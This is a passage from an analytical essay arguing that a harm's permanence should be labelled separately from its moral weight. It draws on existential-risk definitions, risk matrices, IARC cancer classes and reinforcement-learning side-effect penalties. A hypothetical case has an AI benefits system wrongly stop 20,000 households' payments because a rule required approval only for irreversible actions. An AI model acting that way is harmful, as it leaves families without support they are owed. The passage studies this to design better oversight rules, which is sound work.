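| 2% | $10 or $30 | $87 million |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | −$162 million |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $506 million |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $341 million |

In the first row, waiting is slightly better, although adopting the policy today would have a positive net value of $0.5 billion. Halving the rate of decay makes it better to act now, but this is partly because a pollutant that lasts longer does more damage in total. When the future damage is more uncertain, waiting is better at either rate of decay, because there is an even chance that the pollutant will turn out to be harmless, in which case acting now would have wasted the $2 billion.

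Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, adds that both effects grow with the amount of uncertainty and the speed at which people can resolve it. According to the economist Charles Sims, the irreversibility of the policy's costs is often the more important of the two. The irreversibility of damage is therefore not enough to show that a government should act early to prevent it.

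Precautions against AI can also differ in permanence. If a company fears that one of its models is dangerous, it can switch the model off and keep a secure copy of the weights, or it can delete every copy. Keeping a copy lets the company restore the model if the fear proves mistaken. Deletion is permanent, but it removes the risk that someone will steal the weights. To compare the two, the company needs to know how permanent each precaution is, as well as how permanent the harm would be.

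## Permanence and moral weight

If a company deletes every copy of a dangerous model, some people will praise it and others will call the deletion a waste, though they may all agree that nobody can restore the weights. The argument for keeping permanence apart from moral weight starts from disagreements like this:

1. The permanence of a harm is a matter of fact, about whether anyone can restore the earlier state.
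2. Its moral weight is a judgement about how much the harm should count.
3. People who agree on a harm's permanence can disagree about its moral weight.
4. So a single label for both hides what people disagree about.

### Testing the argument

An obvious reply to the first premise is that permanence is a matter of fact only once someone has chosen a standard for recovery, and that this choice is a value judgement. The family's choice between scans and original prints is an example.

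The reply is correct, but choosing a standard is different from judging how much the loss matters. Suppose a fire destroys an old forest. One official will call it restored when trees cover the land again, in perhaps 40 years, and another only when the same species live there. The stricter official might still think losing the forest was acceptable if it saved a nearby town, while the other might consider even 40 years without trees a disaster. The two judgements can influence each other, because someone who never cared about the forest will probably accept any trees as a replacement. But if the label includes its standard, people who would have chosen a different one can still check the label.

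Moral realists would object to the contrast between fact and judgement because they think there are facts about what matters morally. The argument is compatible with their view, since it depends only on people settling questions of permanence and moral weight in different ways. An engineer can examine a disk to find out whether a family's photographs are still on it, but examining it won't show how much their loss should count against the convenience of using an AI agent.

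Moral weight can also depend on permanence without being the same thing, so it is still useful to label permanence separately. Similarly, the price of a flat depends partly on its floor area, but buyers still want to know the area.

People can agree that human extinction would be permanent and still disagree about its moral weight. Hardly anyone expects an extinct species to return, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes how far opinions differ on how bad extinction would be. If the goodness of an outcome is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss. It is less clear how bad it is on "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think extinction bad, and some think it would be an improvement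 because of what humans do to other animals.

A label that combines permanence with moral weight makes it hard to tell why reviewers disagree. Suppose one reviewer rates a deletion 9 out of 10 for "irreversible seriousness" and another rates it 4. If they disagree about whether a backup exists, they should ask a technician, but a technician can't help if they agree that the files are gone and disagree about how much the files mattered.

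Separate labels don't reduce the disagreement. Greaves says people with different values will disagree either about which events count as catastrophes or about how bad catastrophes are, and she doubts that either arrangement is clearly better for discussion. But her point is about how to define a single term, and someone handling the deletion still needs to know whether to call the technician.

### Cases where permanence and moral weight come apart

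The parking memo in case A, irreversible but trivial, is enough to show that permanence doesn't guarantee great moral weight.

Case B, the three months without benefit payments, has heavy moral weight although its label is "compensable". But some of the hardship was irreversible, so it is an imperfect example of a weighty harm that isn't permanent. A clearer example is a patient who wakes during an operation and feels every cut for ten minutes, then recovers completely and is given a drug that removes all memory of the pain. The patient's body and mind are as they would have been without the pain, but most people would still consider those ten minutes a serious harm. They are permanent only in the sense that nobody can change the past, which is the sense in which Sunstein calls every loss irreversible.

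Greaves describes a much larger case, which she admits is unrealistic. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all living in constant torture. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, this could reduce the expected value of the future by as much as extinction would.

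Whether that loss is permanent depends on the date from which it is measured. Measured from the 2020s, it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large part of the future's value. But people alive in 2300 have as good a future ahead of them as they would have had otherwise. If "permanent" means that the world never recovers, the loss has to be measured by the future still ahead, and it is temporary. The victims' deaths are permanent, but the case is so terrible because of the torture.

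Permanent changes can also be good. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, and people hope its eradication will last forever. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. Their example is the origin of life. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a possible past example and "friendly" advanced AI as a possible future one. Irreversibility would usually be a reason to welcome such a change more.

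These cases leave open whether permanence makes a harm weightier when everything else is equal.

### The case for letting permanence add weight

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, argue that permanence adds to a harm's moral weight. They sort more than 66 types of harm into eleven categories and treat reversibility and duration as attributes that change a harm's "ethical severity". They argue that an irreversible harm is more severe because those responsible cannot repair it or compensate for it, and that the severity rises sharply when the harm is also long-lasting.

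This view fits many ordinary judgements. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window can apologise and pay for a new one, and that may settle the matter. If they kill the neighbour's dog, they can still apologise and pay, but nothing they do will make up for the loss.

Khan and Prithula rank the eleven categories by irreversibility, from most to least:

1. Environmental and ecological
2. Physical infrastructure
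3. Physical or medical
4. Psychological and cognitive
5. Reputation or identity
6. Social, cultural and political
7. Digital and technological
8. Legal, political or expressive
9. Social or relational
10. Economic and corporate
11. Financial or occupational

They give a short reason for each position but no general rule for the order. Environmental harm comes first because extinction and the collapse of ecosystems are often irreversible. Financial harm comes last because restitution, new jobs, insurance or welfare can usually reverse it. This reasoning counts compensation as reversal, so the bottom of the list includes many harms that a stricter scheme would call compensable.

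Khan and Prithula rank harm to infrastructure above physical harm, which is odd. They describe the collapse of a bridge or dam as partly reversible but say that loss of life can make it irreversible, and those deaths are physical harms.

The ranks are also a poor guide to individual events. The lost photographs in case C would probably be a digital harm, which ranks seventh because people can often restore data from backups, but these photographs have no backup. The missing payments in case B would be a financial harm, which ranks last, although they have more moral weight than the photographs. Khan and Prithula could accept this, because they also consider who suffers a harm and how long it lasts.

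### How the verdict changes with the ethical theory

Khan and Prithula then ask how much irreversibility matters in eleven ethical theories. They give these verdicts:

| Theory | Importance of irreversibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (the best act produces the most well-being) | High | The damage lasts |
| Environmental ethics | Core concern | Lost species and ecosystems don't return |
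| Rawlsian justice (priority for the worst off) | High | Nothing can offset the loss |
| Ethics of care (relationships come first) | High | Trust may never recover |
| Pragmatism (practical results decide) | High | People have fewer options later |
| Existentialist ethics (freedom and responsibility) | Significant | The harm defines whoever caused it, with no chance of redemption |
| Virtue ethics (good character) | Depends on the case | Causing such harm may show a lack of prudence |
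| Social contract theory (rules that rational people would accept) | Depends on the case | Rational people would reject a system that permits such harm |
| Rights-based ethics | Minor | Violating a right is wrong even if someone remedies it |
| Deontology (moral duties) | Secondary | A wrong act stays wrong even if someone undoes the harm |
| Natural law (acts should fit natural purposes) | Not decisive | The consequences don't determine whether an act is right |

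Two people can agree on how long a forest takes to regrow and still disagree about whether cutting it down is acceptable. A utilitarian might tolerate cutting down a forest that can regrow if the benefits are large enough. A deontologist might oppose it whether or not the forest can regrow, because it breaks a duty to future people.

The table therefore supports separate labels, even though Khan and Prithula want irreversibility to count towards ethical severity. Their general claim that irreversibility makes a harm more severe fits some of the theories much better than others. If an incident database built that claim into its labels, a deontologist would have to work out how much of each score came from permanence and subtract it.

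The contrast with deontology is less sharp than the table suggests, because whether an act is wrong is a different question from how much its harm should count. A deontologist may think hitting a stranger is always wrong and still think blinding someone is worse than giving them a black eye, partly because a black eye heals.

The utilitarian reason in the table concerns duration, which many measures of severity already include. The pragmatist reason concerns keeping options open, which an analysis of when to act can count separately. The existentialist reason concerns the person who caused the harm, not the victim. The loss of any chance of repair is therefore the most distinctive reason for giving permanence extra moral weight.

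This reason is stronger before an act than after it. Someone choosing between the risks of two equally severe harms should usually prefer the risk of the repairable one, because people may repair it. Once the harm has happened, the possibility of repair helps the victim only if someone repairs it. Suppose a regime steals two paintings, burns one, and gives the other to a museum that refuses to return it. Neither owner has their painting back. Only the burned painting is gone forever, but the museum commits a further wrong each time it refuses to return the other. A reversible harm that nobody reverses could therefore deserve as much moral weight as an irreversible one, or more.

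Khan and Prithula record reversibility as its own attribute before using it to judge severity, so their approach is closer to separating the two than their conclusion suggests. People who share their view can use a stated rule to give permanence extra weight, without requiring others to do the same.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

Longtermists, who think that effects on the distant future matter a great deal morally, have to consider how long a change will last. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, propose a way to do this without confusing a change's duration with its value. They divide the value of an event's effect on some feature of the world into three factors:

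ΔV = Sig × Per × Con

- **Significance** is the average value that the feature adds per unit of time.
- **Persistence** is how long the feature lasts.
- **Contingency** is the share of that time that depends on the event.

In symbols, let T be the feature's duration if the event happens, ΔT the difference the event makes to that duration, and ΔV the difference it makes to the feature's total value. Then:

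Sig = ΔV / ΔT, Per = T, Con = ΔT / T

In their example, a feature of the world would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods if present. Without the event, it is present only in periods 2 and 3; with the event, it is present in all four. Its persistence is 4 and its contingency is 2/4, or 0.5. The event adds 1 + 8 = 9 units over two extra periods, so the significance is 4.5. Multiplying the factors gives 4.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 9, the total extra value.

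The framework also applies to harms. Suppose an AI surveillance system lowers the well-being of a country's citizens by 10 units a year. The country would have kept the system for 20 years anyway, but parliament writes it into the constitution and the system lasts 50. The significance is −10, the persistence is 50 and the contingency is 30/50, or 0.6, so the value of parliament's decision is −10 × 50 × 0.6 = −300. If the system had raised well-being by 10 units a year, the value would be +300 but the persistence would still be 50, so persistence alone can't distinguish a lasting harm from a lasting benefit.

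Persistence differs slightly from permanence because it measures how long a state lasts, regardless of whether anyone could end it. MacAskill and colleagues mention the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards as a feature someone might evaluate. The layout has lasted since the 1870s, although any typist can choose another in a computer's settings. It therefore has high persistence but low permanence, at least for an individual.

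Uncertainty makes the factors harder to combine. Suppose a harm is equally likely to be mild and long, with a loss of 1 unit a year for 100 years, or intense and short, with a loss of 10 units a year for 2 years. Assume the harm depends entirely on the event, so the contingency is 1. The expected loss is the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. But an analyst who multiplied the average annual loss, 5.5, by the average duration, 51 years, would get 280.5. To avoid this error, MacAskill and colleagues define significance under uncertainty as the expected change in value divided by the expected change in duration. Here that is −60/51, or about −1.18, and multiplying it by 51 gives the correct expected change of −60.

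In this version, persistence is the expected duration, so it includes the chance that the feature exists. A 10% chance of a law that lasts 100 years has a persistence of 10 years, the same as a law that is certain to last 10 years. MacAskill and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that treats probability as a separate factor, so the first law has a persistence of 100 years and a probability of 0.1. They are agnostic about which version is more useful in practice.

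### Permanence in existential risk

Definitions of existential risk often include permanence. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly writes that losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The three kinds of catastrophe he lists are extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a dystopia that people can't escape.

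Bostrom had already combined permanence with severity in *Existential Risks* (2002), which divides harms into "endurable" and "terminal". People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, even if it causes great destruction. A terminal one kills them or irreversibly cripples their chances of living the life they want. For one person, terminal harms include death, permanent severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison.

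But both philosophers distinguish permanence from severity. Ord excludes new dark ages from the subject of *The Precipice*, "terrible though they would be", because humanity could recover from them. Bostrom also considers a future in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it can but uses it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later, and "dismally" means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have. A permanent flaw that left humanity with 99% of that value would be irremediable but not dismal.

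Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition, since one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

### Is it the permanence or the size of the loss?

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

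With a world population of 8 billion, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people and the larger one kills 80 million more. All of these deaths are permanent, and most of them occur in both wars. Parfit held his view because only the larger war ends human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in that time, assuming a population of a billion. That is more than a million times the number alive today.

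To see whether permanence or the size of the loss matters more, suppose an unstoppable asteroid will destroy all life on Earth in a year. If a war killed everyone today, human extinction would be just as permanent as it would be without the asteroid. But humanity would lose one year instead of perhaps a billion, so by Parfit's reasoning the loss would be far smaller. On this view, permanence makes extinction so bad because it deprives humanity of so much for so long.

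Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave permanence out of their definition. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, because they think Bostrom's definition handles some cases badly. In one such case, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and people have only a slight chance of escaping. If they do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, but they would still have had good reason to prevent the takeover. Greaves uses a similar case with a 1% chance of escape. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, the takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 1.

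The two definitions treat several cases differently:

| Case | Is the loss permanent? | Share of expected value lost | Bostrom's definition | Expected-value definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | Yes | All | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| World regime with a 1% chance of escape | Probably | 99% | Unclear | Catastrophe |
| Astronomical suffering that ends by 2200 | No | As much as in extinction | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe |
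| A lasting 5% reduction in the value of the future | Yes | 5% | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |

Greaves favours a definition close to that of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but sees a practical reason to add a condition of permanence. The condition would focus attention on the realistic cases that worry people, which involve lasting losses. Used this way, permanence helps select cases to study but does not explain why they matter.

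The last row comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. In its example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but authoritarian control and the loss of cultural and moral diversity would permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without such a government, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. Following Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would mean choosing the government even though it is the worse option.

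Both losses in this example are permanent, and the smaller one matters more because it is certain. Someone who looked only for losses that are both permanent and drastic would miss it, and the label "irreversible" would not cover it if reserved for disasters.

### Whose values decide what was lost?

Measuring a loss requires a view about what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. They note that, under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. This puts such a world in the same broad category as extinction in a nuclear war, which they suspect many people would find strange.

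Bostrom calls this kind of outcome "permanent stagnation" and says that its criteria are purely descriptive. Whether humanity ever reaches a certain level of technology is a factual question, but listing stagnation as a catastrophe depends on the belief that advanced technology would bring enormous benefits. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical question of which futures are good or bad. They apply the argument from fact and value to a whole field instead of a label.

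If researchers separated permanence completely from moral weight, they would have little basis for choosing which permanent changes to study. Greaves argues that the reason for discussing existential catastrophes is how bad they would be, and that a definition limited to extinction would miss cases such as permanent totalitarian rule. Researchers can still state the values they used to choose a case and then investigate separately whether anyone could reverse the change.

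Bostrom also gives a reason to care about permanence that doesn't depend on knowing what is valuable. People may be badly mistaken about what makes a future good, so preserving humanity's ability to recognise its mistakes and change course has great option value. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, the future they chose might be deeply flawed in a way they couldn't yet see. Being able to change the wish later might limit the harm to a few generations instead of everything that came after.

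## What goes wrong when permanence stands in for badness

People who disagree about what makes a future good can still check whether a file has a backup. That makes it tempting to use permanence as a proxy for badness, a proxy being a measured property that people use in place of another that is harder to measure. The AI provider that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability has almost written this substitution into its definition of risk. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, spells out the three factors:

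risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The provider's method uses duration and speed of onset in place of severity, and has no term for how many people a hazard affects or how intensely. The parking memo in case A reaches the wrong address instantly and permanently, so it would presumably score highly on both. The evaluation gave the provider no marks for defining its method precisely, partly because it's unclear how the provider scores each component.

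### One vase or a hundred

AI safety researchers met the problem early in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent has no reason to walk around a vase. Designers can't list everything an agent shouldn't break, so researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several candidates. In each case the agent's reward at every step is:

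r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

The plainest choice for d is unreachability:

d = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

R is the reachability of the baseline from the current state. In the simplest version, it is the chance that the agent can ever return to the baseline. The penalty is 0 if the agent is sure to be able to return (R = 1) and 1 if it can't (R = 0). Another version also penalizes slow returns by multiplying R by 0.99 for every step the return takes. If the baseline is ten steps away, R is about 0.90 and the penalty is about 0.10.

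In both versions the penalty can't exceed 1, so an action that breaks one vase gets the same penalty as an action that breaks a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test to show the consequences. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the side and could later push it back. But the agent would then be on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the starting state exactly. Both pushes therefore get a penalty of 1, which gives the agent no reason to take the longer route. The researchers tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300, and even with the best of them the agent pushed the box into the corner, just as it did with no penalty. This is partly because the standard of recovery treats the agent's own position as something to restore.

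Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/n) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum covers all n possible states s, so d is the average loss of reachability. In the box test, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing it to the side. Agents with this penalty took the safe route.

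Two other tests concerned the choice of baseline, which can be the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, or the one that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action.

| Test | Behaviour to avoid | Unreachability penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Pushing the box into a corner | Failed with every baseline | Passed with every baseline |
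| Sushi | Taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it | Passed with every baseline | Failed when the baseline was the starting state |
| Vase | Taking a vase off a belt for a reward, then putting it back to break | Failed in one version when the baseline was never acting | Failed in most versions when the baseline was never acting |

The sushi failure happens because eating is irreversible. An agent that loses reward whenever the starting state becomes harder to reach has a reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi. When the baseline was the starting state, the unreachability penalty avoided this failure only because it was already at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it did not influence the agent's choices. Relative reachability passed all three tests when the baseline was the state that would have resulted without the agent's latest action.

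Even so, relative reachability is a limited measure of size. A room with ten vases, each either intact or broken, has 1,024 possible states. Breaking one vase rules out half of them, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for breaking two, about 0.97 for five and about 0.999 for all ten, so the second five vases add only 0.03. The measure also counts states without regard to their value. If a computer holds a shopping list and a family's only photographs, deleting either file rules out half of the possible combinations, so the penalties are equal. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would fix the penalty by adding information about severity, which irreversibility doesn't measure.

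### Later work on side effects

Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, so Krakovna and colleagues could calculate it only in tiny grid worlds. Alexander Turner and colleagues then proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents avoided side effects in simple environments even when the other goals were random. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the idea is that an action with large effects on many other goals probably has a large effect on what people really want.

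SafeLife was a harder test. In this game, patterns of living and dead cells evolve by themselves, and the effects of one careless move can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that both kinds of penalty needed more research before anyone could use them in such large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to the game with a single extra goal, because random goals would have required far too much training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed penalty strength with one that adjusts while the agent runs, and guarantees a limit on how often the agent breaks its constraints.

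These methods measure how much an action changes what the agent can do afterwards, instead of asking whether the agent can undo it. An agent that stops a family's benefits can restart them at any time, so its own abilities hardly change even though the family goes hungry.

### Large harms that someone can repair

Suppose the benefits agency in case B has one safety rule for its AI system: a person must approve any irreversible action, and the system may do everything else by itself. Case B then unfolds as follows:

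1. The system wrongly concludes that 20,000 households no longer qualify, and prepares to stop their payments.
2. The software checks whether anyone could undo or compensate for this. The agency could repay all the money, so the answer is yes.
3. The rule doesn't require approval, and the payments stop.
4. Three months later, staff trace the complaints to the system and the agency repays the households.

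Under the same rule, the system couldn't send the parking memo to an outside address without asking someone.

The software made no mistake in the second step. Kang and colleagues compared their graded score for recoverability with a critic, an AI model that works much like this rule. The critic judges whether a tool call "cannot be undone or compensated after execution" and answers only "reversible" or "irreversible". "Reversible" is a defensible answer for case B, but a one-word answer cannot include the number of households.

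The cost of repairing a harm is an equally misleading guide to how bad it was. Zhai and colleagues describe the cost of undoing a reversible action as typically small, which is what matters for their purpose of letting users change their minds. The agency might need only an afternoon to send out the missed payments, but by then the households have gone without 60,000 monthly payments between them.

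A reversible mistake does more harm the longer it takes someone to reverse it. If a clerk had caught this one on the first day, the families would have lost 20,000 household-days of income support instead of about 1.8 million. The rule relied on people to correct reversible mistakes, but it removed the review at which a clerk might have noticed this one and gave nobody the job of looking for such mistakes.

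Even a payment that arrives one day late can have an irreversible effect, such as a parent skipping a meal. A defender of the rule could point out that some of the hardship in case B is irreversible too, but if any irreversible effect is enough to require a review, the agency will have to review almost every delay. Limiting reviews to delays with substantial effects would require someone to judge severity.

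A better rule would make that judgement explicit. It could require approval for any action that could cause harm of high severity, or irreversible harm of at least moderate severity. The table applies both rules to an action that could lead to each case.

| Case | Irreversible actions only | Severity and permanence |
|---|---|---|
| A. Memo to a wrong address | Ask | Go ahead |
| B. Three months without payments | Go ahead | Ask |
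| C. The only copy of the photographs | Ask | Ask |
| D. AI-enabled disaster | Ask | Ask |

The second rule is more expensive to run, because someone has to estimate severity in advance.

### Multiplying the scores

A risk team might score each harm for permanence (1 to 4), severity (1 to 5) and likelihood (1 to 5), then multiply the scores. The parking memo scores 4 for permanence, 1 for severity and 3 for likelihood, which gives 12. A nationwide failure of card payments, which the banks fully fix a few days later, scores 1, 5 and 2, which gives 10, so the memo ranks above it.

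| Harm | Levels | Product with severity numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product with severity numbered 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking memo | 4, 1, 3 | 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 |
| Payments failure | 1, 5, 2 | 1 × 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 81 × 2 = 162 |

Under the first numbering the memo is the worse problem, and under the second the payments failure is more than 13 times worse. The ranking depends on the numbering, as it also does when people multiply only severity and probability. The payments failure ranks as worse once the top level of severity counts for more than six times the bottom one. A failure that stops millions of people from buying food is surely more than six times as bad as a stray memo about parking.

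Scoring severity from 1 to 5 compresses enormous differences into a factor of five, while permanence can multiply the total by four. A trivial but permanent harm can therefore outrank a serious temporary one. If the severity score already includes duration, multiplying by permanence also counts duration twice.

The product also doesn't show which scores produced it. A product of 12 could describe an irreversible trifle or a fairly severe harm that is easy to reverse. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses a similar product for errors in radiotherapy, multiplying severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. The report acknowledges that this multiplication isn't formally valid and that a larger product doesn't reliably mean a higher risk. Krisper objects to the detection score in particular, since being able to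 detect a hazard doesn't reduce the damage it does. Permanence raises the same difficulty, since being irreversible doesn't make a harm affect four times as many people.

Arithmetic with levels can work if each level stands for a known quantity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives each level of likelihood a range of odds ten times higher than the one below. Its level 5, for example, runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If each level of severity also meant ten times as much harm, a team could rank expected harms by adding the two levels, because adding exponents of ten is the same as multiplying the quantities. The memo would score 1 + 3 = 4 and the payments failure 5 + 2 = 7, so the expected harm from the payments failure would be about 1,000 times greater. According to Krisper, the car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds levels in this way, though he finds its definitions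 of them ambiguous.

Another option is to avoid arithmetic. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks the severity of AI harms without assuming how far apart the levels are, partly because the distance between a psychological harm and a financial one may be meaningless. The drawback is that some pairs of harms then have no overall order. The memo ranks higher on permanence and likelihood, but the payments failure ranks higher on severity, so someone has to decide which matters more.

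### Worse than a coin toss

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid of frequency and severity levels. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can also give a smaller risk the higher rating. When more severe hazards tend to be rarer, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

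Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) give the example behind this result in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* Their matrix has two levels each of frequency and severity. It rates hazards as high risk if they are high on both, low risk if they are low on both, and medium risk otherwise. In the example, frequency falls by the same amount as severity rises.

Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is a medium risk, and its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is a low risk, but its expected harm is higher, at 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Under these assumptions, expected harm is below 0.125 for every medium risk and at least 0.125 for every low one. Whenever the matrix rates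 two of these hazards differently, it therefore puts them in the wrong order, whereas a random ranking would be right half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect Cox's condition, a negative correlation between probability and consequences, to hold in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because safety work has already made the most serious hazards rare. Cox also writes, in a passage that the information company Wolters Kluwer quotes, that a matrix can be very useful when probability and consequences rise together.

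The practical damage may be smaller than the theory suggests. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a more detailed matrix on 12 infections spread by blood transfusion, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox requires. The matrix grouped together low risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but it didn't rank any low risk above a medium one. The researchers could produce that error only by adding invented infections that fitted the pattern of the data. They advise continuing to use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

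A risk matrix designed to avoid some rating errors can still give a very severe harm the lowest priority. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's three requirements. The top category must contain larger risks than the bottom one, a small change must not move a hazard straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should get equal ratings as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour design for a three-by-three matrix meets all three. It gives the lowest priority to everything in the lowest row of probability, however severe, and that row would include Case D, the disaster that kills a million people. The severity scale also has a fixed top, so it can't show that one harm in the top level may be a million times larger than another.

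Oil companies' risk matrices can hide differences in the size of financial losses in the same way. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of work by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes a matrix that gives the top score to any loss above $20 million. A $50 billion loss, on the scale of BP's from its Gulf of Mexico blowout, would therefore score the same as one just over $20 million. Of the 30 industry papers they surveyed, five gave the worst outcomes the lowest numbers and the rest gave them the highest. That choice alone can reverse a ranking.

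### How the public reads a class

In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), added processed meat to Group 1, its class for things that cause cancer in humans, which already included tobacco and asbestos. IARC assigns things to classes based on how strong the evidence is. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) states that the classification does not measure how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure.

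The Daily Mail, however, told readers a few days before the announcement that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes" (quoted in Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking*, 2015). A Reuters story on Scientific American's website, *Processed Meats Pose Same Cancer Risk as Smoking, Asbestos* (Trompiz, 2015), quoted an IARC official as saying that the risk to an individual remains small, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

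Full Fact gives the risk figures that the class leaves out. About 6 in 100 people get bowel cancer in their lifetime, and about 7 would if all 100 ate 50 grams of processed meat every day. Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day raises the chance of lung cancer from about 1 in 100 to more than 20 in 100. So the meat causes about one extra case per 100 people and the cigarettes cause more than 19, not counting the other cancers that smoking causes.

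Hackwill (2015), in *IARC risks confusion with report on cancer-causing meats*, quotes the IARC researcher Dana Loomis explaining the difference between evidence and risk, and how much more dangerous tobacco is than meat. But a reader who sees bacon, tobacco and asbestos on one list has already compared them. IARC had put mobile phones in a lower class, and the website Understanding Uncertainty noticed that newspapers could make them sound alarming by naming exhaust fumes and the pesticide DDT from the same class, or harmless by naming coffee and talcum powder. "Irreversible" could likewise sound trivial or grave depending on whether the example beside it is a stray memo or a dead patient.

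Readers can make a similar mistake with numbered classes. International transport rules divide dangerous goods into nine classes, and their numerical order "is not that of the degree of danger", according to a paper from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, on aligning its version with the UN's model rules. Battery acid is in Class 8 and infectious substances are in Class 6, though most people would consider a spill of Ebola virus more dangerous than a spill of battery acid. The reversibility classes R0 to R4 are easier to misread this way because their numbers do rank permanence. A user who knows that R4 is more permanent than R2 may assume that it is also more dangerous.

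A correct explanation may not be enough to prevent the mistake. In *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020) gave three groups in an online survey different versions of an IARC press release about mobile phones and cancer. The first group read the original. The second read a version with added text presenting it as an assessment of how large the risk was, and the third read one with added text presenting it as a finding about whether phones could cause harm. Fewer people in the third group mistook the release for a risk assessment, but all three groups thought phones were about equally dangerous.

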